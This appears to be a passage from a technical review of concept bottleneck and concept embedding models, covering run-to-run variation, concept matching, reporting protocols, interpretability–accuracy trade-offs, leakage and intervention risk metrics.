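If two runs give a bone spur probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the mean is 0.5 and the disagreement is $1 - 0.47 = 0.53$ bits. If both give 0.5, the disagreement is 0, because the runs are equally unsure. A radiologist could use this measure to find predictions that depend on which run was used.

### Matching concepts that have no labels

In a model that learns concepts without labels, such as a SENN, the third concept of one run may correspond to the seventh concept of another, or to its opposite. Before comparing runs, a researcher has to match their concepts. One way is to compute the correlation between every concept $h_i^A$ of run A and every concept $h_j^B$ of run B on the same images, then find the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ with the highest average:

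$$\max_{\pi} \; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \big|\operatorname{corr}\big(h_i^A,\, h_{\pi(i)}^B\big)\big|$$

Pairing the two most correlated concepts first can give a poor overall match. Suppose the first concept of run A has correlations of 0.90 and 0.80 with the two concepts of run B, and the second concept of run A has correlations of 0.85 and 0.10 with them. Taking the 0.90 pair first leaves the 0.10 pair, for an average of 0.50. The other pairing averages 0.825.

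With thousands of concepts, some pairs of concepts from different runs will match well by chance. Researchers should therefore choose the pairs on one set of images, measure their correlations on another, and compare the result with a control that shuffles the images of one run. Large sparse autoencoders may also learn concepts in one run that have no counterpart in another, so the share of concepts without a good match is worth reporting.

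Feng and colleagues use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which does not require matching individual concepts between runs. It uses all the concepts at once to compare which images are similar in each run. But one run could learn spur severity and joint-space narrowing as separate concepts while another learns their sum and difference, scaled to the same overall size. The CKA score would then be perfect even though no single concept matches, so CKA is unsuitable for checking whether a named concept is still learned after retraining.

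### A reporting protocol

Five runs per design are a reasonable minimum, and detecting small differences takes more. If both designs have an SD of 2.5 points, the 95% interval for their difference extends about 5.7 points either way with three runs each, 3.6 with five and 2.3 with ten. A report should give the number of runs and define the "±" sign wherever it appears. It should also list what varied between runs (starting weights, data order, data split or tuning) and what stayed fixed.

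Pairing the runs can make a comparison much more precise. In the example with accuracies of 70%, 73% and 76%, suppose a second design scores 69%, 71.5% and 75% on the same three data splits. The mean difference is 1.2 points. Treating the runs as separate samples gives an interval from −5.6 to 8.0. Pairing them by split gives differences of 1, 1.5 and 1 points, and an interval from 0.4 to 1.9. Pairing helps only if the runs share something that affects the result, such as a data split or a trained encoder. Using the same seed number for two different architectures may not help. Independent and sequential CBMs are easy to pair because both can use the same encoder.

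Papers should also report the spread across seeds for each concept. If the accuracy of each of 112 concepts varied independently with an SD of 2 points, their mean would have an SD of only 0.2 points. A stable average can therefore hide concepts whose accuracy varies widely between runs. When comparing two designs concept by concept, a researcher should expect five or six of the 112 95% intervals to exclude zero by chance.

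With so few runs, a paper has room to report every result, including failed runs. An entry for five invented runs could be "72.8% (SD 0.5, 95% interval 72.2–73.4; runs: 72.1, 72.6, 72.9, 73.0, 73.4)".

Researchers who plan to choose one model for use should fix the selection rule before anyone sees the test results. The best of ten runs scores about 1.5 SDs above their average by luck alone, or nearly 4 points when the SD is 2.5. Luck also affects selection on other criteria, such as fairness. Feng and colleagues' ten deliberately varied CelebA models had similar accuracy, but their fairness gaps between groups ranged from 0.001 to 0.059. Feng and colleagues suggest choosing the fairest model, but its true gap is probably larger than the measured one, because it was chosen for having the smallest measured gap. They also warn that having many models to choose from invites cherry-picking, and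 recommend setting the criteria in advance, applying them to held-out data and reporting all the models alongside the chosen one.

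## Is there a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy?

The question can refer to three trade-offs. Forcing predictions through concepts may make a model's answers less accurate than a black box's. Giving the task more weight in training may make the concept predictions less accurate. Models with higher task accuracy may also be harder to interpret for reasons that concept accuracy doesn't measure, such as leakage. A model can avoid one of these trade-offs and still have another.

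### Does a bottleneck cost task accuracy?

To measure this drop in accuracy, Koh and colleagues trained standard models with the same architecture as their CBMs but no concept loss. They also trained a multi-task network, which learns to predict the concepts alongside the answer but doesn't have to compute the answer from them. The table shows their test errors.

| Model | Learns from concept labels | Knee grade (RMSE) | Bird species |
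|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | no | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Standard, without the narrow concept-sized layer | no | 0.443 | 17.3% |
| Multi-task | yes | 0.425 | 16.2% |
| Joint CBM | yes | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Independent CBM | yes | 0.435 | 24.0% |

On the knee dataset, the joint CBM was more accurate than the standard model. On the bird dataset, its error rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than the standard model's, and the independent CBM's was 6.5 points higher. All three differences are several times larger than the spread between runs. Removing the narrow layer from the standard model made almost no difference, so the CBMs' lower accuracy on the birds comes from tying that layer to the concepts rather than from its size.

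The multi-task network shows how much the concept labels help without a bottleneck. On the knee dataset, it improved on the standard model by 0.016, compared with 0.023 for the joint CBM, and the 0.007 difference is about as large as the variation between runs. Most of the joint CBM's advantage there may therefore come from the extra labels. On the bird dataset, the joint CBM trails the multi-task network by 3.7 points, so comparing it only with the standard model understates how much the bottleneck reduces accuracy.

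Koh and colleagues also worked out when a bottleneck should help in a simple linear case. The input has $d$ numbers. Each of the $k$ concepts is a weighted sum of them plus noise with variance $\sigma_C^2$, and the label is a weighted sum of the concepts plus noise with variance $\sigma_Y^2$. They compare an independent bottleneck model with an ordinary regression from input to label. A model's excess error is the amount by which its mean squared error exceeds that of the best possible predictor. As the number of training examples grows,

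$$\frac{\text{excess error with bottleneck}}{\text{excess error without}} \;\leq\; 1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right)\frac{\sigma_Y^2}{\sigma_Y^2 + \sigma_C^2}$$

The ordinary regression estimates $d$ weights from labels that contain both kinds of noise. The bottleneck model learns the concepts from data with only the concept noise, and then needs just $k$ weights to predict the label. With 100 input numbers, 10 concepts, a label noise of 4 and a concept noise of 1, the bound is $1 - 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.28$, so the bottleneck removes at least 72% of the excess error. Swapping the two noise levels raises the bound to 0.82.

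This result assumes that the concepts are sufficient, meaning that the label depends on the input only through them. If the concepts left out information relevant to the label, the bottleneck model would stay worse than the best predictor however much data it had, while the ordinary regression would keep improving. The knee task comes close to meeting this assumption, since the signs define the grade. The sequential CBM needed only about a quarter of the knee data to match the standard model trained on all of it. On the bird task, the joint CBM was slightly more accurate than the standard model only when training data was scarce.

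Concept bottleneck models (CBMs) can also be more accurate than standard models when test images differ from training images. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The standard model misclassified 62.7% of the test images, while the CBMs misclassified 48% to 50%. Each concept applies to several species and so appears on several backgrounds, which makes the background a poor guide to the concept. The researchers caution that the benefit depends on which concepts are chosen and how the images change.

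More recent results also vary by dataset. Alshami and colleagues trained three hard CBMs, three soft CBMs and a black-box model using the same type of network, and obtained the following task accuracies.

| Dataset | Hard CBMs | Soft CBMs | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 72%, 73%, 73% | 70%, 73%, 74% | 73% |
| Pascal-Part | 52%, 58%, 70% | 80%, 81%, 83% | 89% |

On CUB, the bottleneck doesn't seem to reduce accuracy, but the black box it is compared with is weak. That black box reaches 73%, while Koh and colleagues report 82.5% for their standard model and 80.1% for their joint CBM. The two studies used different networks and training procedures, so matching this black box doesn't show that a CBM could match a stronger one.

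On Pascal-Part, the soft CBMs lost 6 to 9 points of task accuracy and the hard ones lost 19 to 37. The dataset has 89 concepts for only 20 classes. The three hard models predicted the concepts almost equally well (96% or 97%), and one of them reached 70% task accuracy, so missing concepts probably don't explain why the others reached only 52% and 58%. Alshami and colleagues note that hard CBMs can be difficult to train.

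The choice of label predictor can also cause a gap in accuracy. On synthetic data, Parisini and colleagues found that soft CBMs with a high concept weight were clearly more accurate than hard ones only when the label predictor was too simple for the task. On 3dshapes, for example, the soft model scored 99.8% and the hard one 85.4% when a linear label predictor had to learn a nonlinear rule. With a suitable label predictor, both scored 100%.

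### Does more weight on the task cost concept accuracy?

A researcher can test for a trade-off by training joint CBMs with several values of the concept weight $\lambda$ and plotting each model's task error against its concept error. One model dominates another if neither of its errors is higher and at least one is lower. The models that no other model dominates form the frontier.

| $\lambda$ | Task error | Concept error | On the frontier |
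|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 18% | 12% | yes |
| 0.1 | 19% | 6% | yes |
| 1 | 22% | 4% | yes |
| 10 | 24% | 5% | no |

The last model is worse than the third on both errors, so there is no reason to choose it. Among the other three, raising $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 0.1 halves the concept error and adds one point of task error, while raising it from 0.1 to 1 removes only two points of concept error and adds three more points of task error. If the frontier contained only one model, there would be no trade-off between the two errors.

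Koh and colleagues found little trade-off on the knees and some on the birds. Among their three CBMs, none dominated the sequential model on the knees or the joint model on the birds. Training the joint model's encoder on the task did not make its bird concepts less accurate on average. The trade-off on the birds appears only when $\lambda$ is very low or when the plot includes the standard model, which had a lower task error.

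But the standard model doesn't output concepts, so its position on the concept axis depends on how one chooses to assign it a concept error. For the bird data, Koh and colleagues gave it the error of a random predictor, which would be about 50% if the predictor tossed a fair coin. Their linear probe on the same network had an error of 9.3%. Using the probe's error would make the trade-off look much milder, although a probe doesn't let a user correct the concepts.

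With the small-patch encoder of Saralajew and colleagues, the label loss reduced concept accuracy much more, from 90.4% to 70.6%, while raising the probe's species accuracy from 43% to 55%. The ROC-AUC of the concepts also fell, from 83% to 72%, so a badly placed cut-off can't explain the whole drop in concept accuracy.

The type of encoder may explain why joint training was harmful here but not for the joint bird CBM of Koh and colleagues. With class-level labels, an encoder that uses the whole photograph can reduce both losses by recognising the species. An encoder limited to small patches can't do this as well, so the label loss may push its scores away from the concepts. The experiment only compares training with and without the label loss, and an intermediate weight on that loss might give a better compromise.

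Changing the concept weight can also improve one measure of concept quality while worsening another. Alshami and colleagues varied the weight from 0.001 to 1 for six CBMs. Purity was highest at 1 for every model, though the gains were small, while leakage in the soft CBMs barely changed on CUB. On SUB, which swaps one attribute per bird, a higher weight generally made models better at detecting the new attribute but worse at recognizing that the old one was absent. This would happen if stronger concept training just made the models predict "present" more often.

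*Clarity* (2026) objects to frontier analysis because it lets strength on one axis make up for weakness on the other. A model can be on the frontier even though its concepts have lost their meaning for some inputs. The paper proposes a harmonic mean instead, which stays low if either score is low. For scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary mean is 0.5 and the harmonic mean is 0.18. But a single number doesn't show which score was low. A simpler remedy is to set a minimum concept accuracy in advance and ignore the part of the frontier below it.

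### The dispute over concept embedding models

When the concepts are not enough to predict the label, a designer can give the label predictor other information. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) describes a family of models that do this, for example by adding a vector computed from the image. Koh and colleagues warn that such a side channel prevents users from cleanly correcting a concept, because the channel may already contain that concept.

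CEMs represent each concept with a vector instead of a single number. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues presented them as the first concept-based models that need no compromise between task accuracy, interpretability and response to correction. They compared CEMs with joint CBMs and an ordinary network of the same capacity, using five random seeds. On a CelebA task with six concepts for 256 classes, the CEM's task accuracy was 5 points higher than the ordinary network's. On a synthetic task with insufficient concepts, it was up to 45 points higher than that of plain CBMs. Mean concept accuracy was similar for all the concept-based models.

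For interpretability, they used a new measure, the concept alignment score. It groups test inputs into clusters by their representation of one concept, then measures how far the inputs in each cluster share the same true value of that concept. If $\Pi_i$ is the cluster an input belongs to, the score for concept $i$ is

$$h_i = 1 - \frac{H(c_i \mid \Pi_i)}{H(c_i)}$$

The final score averages this over all concepts and many different cluster counts. CEMs scored about as well as plain CBMs or better, which supports the claim that they avoid the trade-off.

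But extra information doesn't lower the score. Suppose a CEM's vectors for "black wings" form four tight clusters, one each for crows, ravens, gulls and robins. With four or more clusters, no cluster mixes birds with and without black wings, so $h_i$ is 1. The vectors also identify the species, but the score is no lower than if they represented wing colour alone.

Parisini and colleagues reply that CEMs are still subject to the trade-off and "favour accuracy over interpretability". They trained CEMs on three synthetic datasets with a range of settings and found that the vectors for a single yes-or-no concept always formed groups that reflected the final label. CEMs whose vectors held more information about the label were more accurate at the task, but concept accuracy showed no such relationship.

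Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues had seen similar structure on CUB. Their vectors for "has white wings" separated birds with white wings from those without, and placed birds of the same species close together within each group. They regarded this as meaningful detail. They also trained a CEM on 28 of the 112 bird concepts and predicted the other 84 from its vectors with 94.3% accuracy, compared with 91.8% for a hybrid CBM. They took this as a sign of interpretability, but vectors that identified the species would give the same result. When a simulated user supplied a few wrong corrections, the CEM lost less accuracy than plain CBMs, and they suggest that even the wrong vector carries useful information about the task.

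The two papers therefore agree on much of what CEMs do. They disagree about whether a concept's representation may contain information beyond the concept. Parisini and colleagues have strong evidence that it does, but they did not measure how much, because they could not subtract the information that the true concepts carry. Some of this leakage may be benign. Still, a user who reads only a CEM's concept probabilities doesn't see all the information behind its answer, so the claim to have overcome the trade-off holds only for measures that don't account for this unseen information.

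The choice of measure also matters when comparing a plain CBM with a CEM on CUB. The table uses results from Alshami and colleagues.

| Measure | CBM | CEM | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | 70% | 73% | CEM |
| Concept accuracy | 95% | 96% | CEM |
| Grounding (EPG with Grad-CAM) | 0.280 | 0.403 | CEM |
| New attribute detected on SUB | 28.3% | 32.6% | CEM |
| Old attribute left out on SUB | 61.2% | 52.3% | CBM |
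| Area under the deletion curve (lower is better) | 0.097 | 0.465 | CBM |

If the second axis measures grounding, the CEM is better on both axes and there is no trade-off. If that axis uses the deletion curve instead, the trade-off is large. The CBM's accuracy collapses after a few concepts are removed, so a user could inspect those few to see what its answers depend on. The CEM stays accurate through many more removals because its evidence is spread over many concept vectors.

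### Combining the measures into one risk score

Alshami and colleagues combine three measures into an "intervention risk", which is meant to indicate how far users can rely on corrections:

$$\text{risk} = \text{CTL} + (1 - \text{EPG}) + (1 - \text{purity})$$

CTL stands for concepts-task leakage, EPG measures grounding, and lower risk is better. In a plot of risk against task accuracy, soft concept bottleneck models (CBMs) tended to be more accurate but riskier than hard CBMs. Hard CBMs were sometimes much less accurate, most of all on PartImageNet, where the concepts are insufficient.

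They call the score a heuristic and report its three parts separately as well. They defend equal weights as a transparent default because each part lies between 0 and 1. They suggest that researchers with a particular use in mind choose other weights before evaluation. But equal weights don't give the parts equal influence. On Pascal-Part, the Grad-CAM EPG of all six models lies between 0.056 and 0.074, so the grounding term is about 0.93 or 0.94 for every model and barely affects their ranking.

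Purity can't reach 1 either, even for a perfect model. Alshami and colleagues convert the variation of information (VI) between a true and a predicted concept into an agreement score:

$$A = \frac{1}{1 + \text{VI}}$$

Purity is the gap between the best and second-best agreement. For a perfectly predicted concept, the best agreement is 1. If another concept is independent of it and each is present in half the images, their VI is 2 bits and their agreement is 1/3, so purity is at most 0.67. If each is present in 5% of images, the VI is 0.57 bits and purity is at most 0.36. A perfect model would therefore look riskier on a dataset with rare concepts, which makes risk scores hard to compare across datasets.

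Two of the metric's three terms also favour hard CBMs for almost the same reason. A soft concept score varies among images with the same true concept value, which lowers its agreement with the concept and lets it carry extra information about the label. The metric therefore penalises softness twice, and part of the reported gap between hard and soft models comes from the formula itself.

The grounding term also depends on the attribution method. On CUB, it makes the hard model AR-CBM 0.12 less risky than the soft model MCBM when computed with Grad-CAM, but 0.02 riskier when computed with Input×Gradient. A researcher could test the whole score by checking whether it predicts the same models' intervention curves. Until then, plotting each measure separately against task accuracy is more informative than the whole score.

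### What a fair comparison needs

The models in a comparison should use the same backbone (the large network that processes the image) and the same pretrained weights. They also need equal tuning effort rather than identical settings, because a learning rate that suits one design may not suit another. The baselines should include a multi-task network, so that the CBM isn't the only model to benefit from concept labels. Parisini and colleagues suggest training a black box as an upper bound on task accuracy. It is a useful reference but not a true bound, because the knee CBMs and the CelebA CEM both beat their black boxes.

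The models being compared should also use the same concepts and the same number of them. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) examined CBMs built by adding a concept layer to an already trained network. When random combinations of the network's features replaced the concepts, task accuracy approached that of the unrestricted network as the number of combinations grew. The learned concepts gave only marginally higher task accuracy than the same number of random combinations.

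In an earlier experiment, *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) gave images of digits meaningless concept labels and used the predicted concepts to tell odd digits from even ones. Task accuracy rose with the number of concepts, even when they were hard (binary), and was always higher with soft concepts. A design that uses more concepts can therefore have higher task accuracy without having better concepts.

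Which design is most accurate can also depend on the number of concepts. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* trained several designs on random subsets of the concepts for CUB and CIFAR10. As the number of concepts grew, models that combine concepts through logical rules became less accurate, while a standard CBM and other more flexible models became more accurate. The paper attributes the difference partly to errors in individual concepts, which flexible models tolerate better. It is therefore safer to compare designs using several different numbers of concepts than just one.

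Finally, model selection shouldn't favour either task accuracy or concept accuracy. Koh and colleagues gave priority to task accuracy when choosing $\lambda$, and chose most other settings for the bird models by task accuracy alone. That is reasonable for building a good classifier, but it can hide models with slightly lower task accuracy and much higher concept accuracy. A neutral study would report the whole frontier, with settings chosen on validation data and errors measured on test data. It would also average several runs at each $\lambda$, since a lucky seed can make one model appear to dominate another.

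### The case against a general trade-off

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, rejects the idea that interpretability must reduce accuracy and argues for designing interpretable models from the start instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) likewise argues that high-stakes decisions probably never require a black box, and advises developers to aim for an equally accurate interpretable model. It adds that most people who use machine learning never try to build one, so the lack of such a model for a given task is weak evidence that one can't be built.

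This argument is about which models could exist, so there can still be a trade-off for a fixed set of concepts. If missing concepts limit accuracy, a designer can add them before giving up on interpretability.

The method in *ANYBOTTLE* works in rounds, adding concepts where the concept-based model still disagrees with a black box. It matched the black box's accuracy on most datasets, came within two points on two others and was more accurate on a set of flower photographs. Its concepts were at least as consistent as those from other methods that used the same number of concepts. However, consistency doesn't show that a concept means what its name suggests. The concepts' meaning needs separate checks because the method selects them to reproduce a black box's answers.

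The knee results support Rudin's position, since a CBM with ten medically relevant signs was more accurate than the standard network. The bird results support it less clearly. Some CBMs and CEMs match a black box's accuracy on CUB, but several seem to do so partly by using species information not captured by their concepts.
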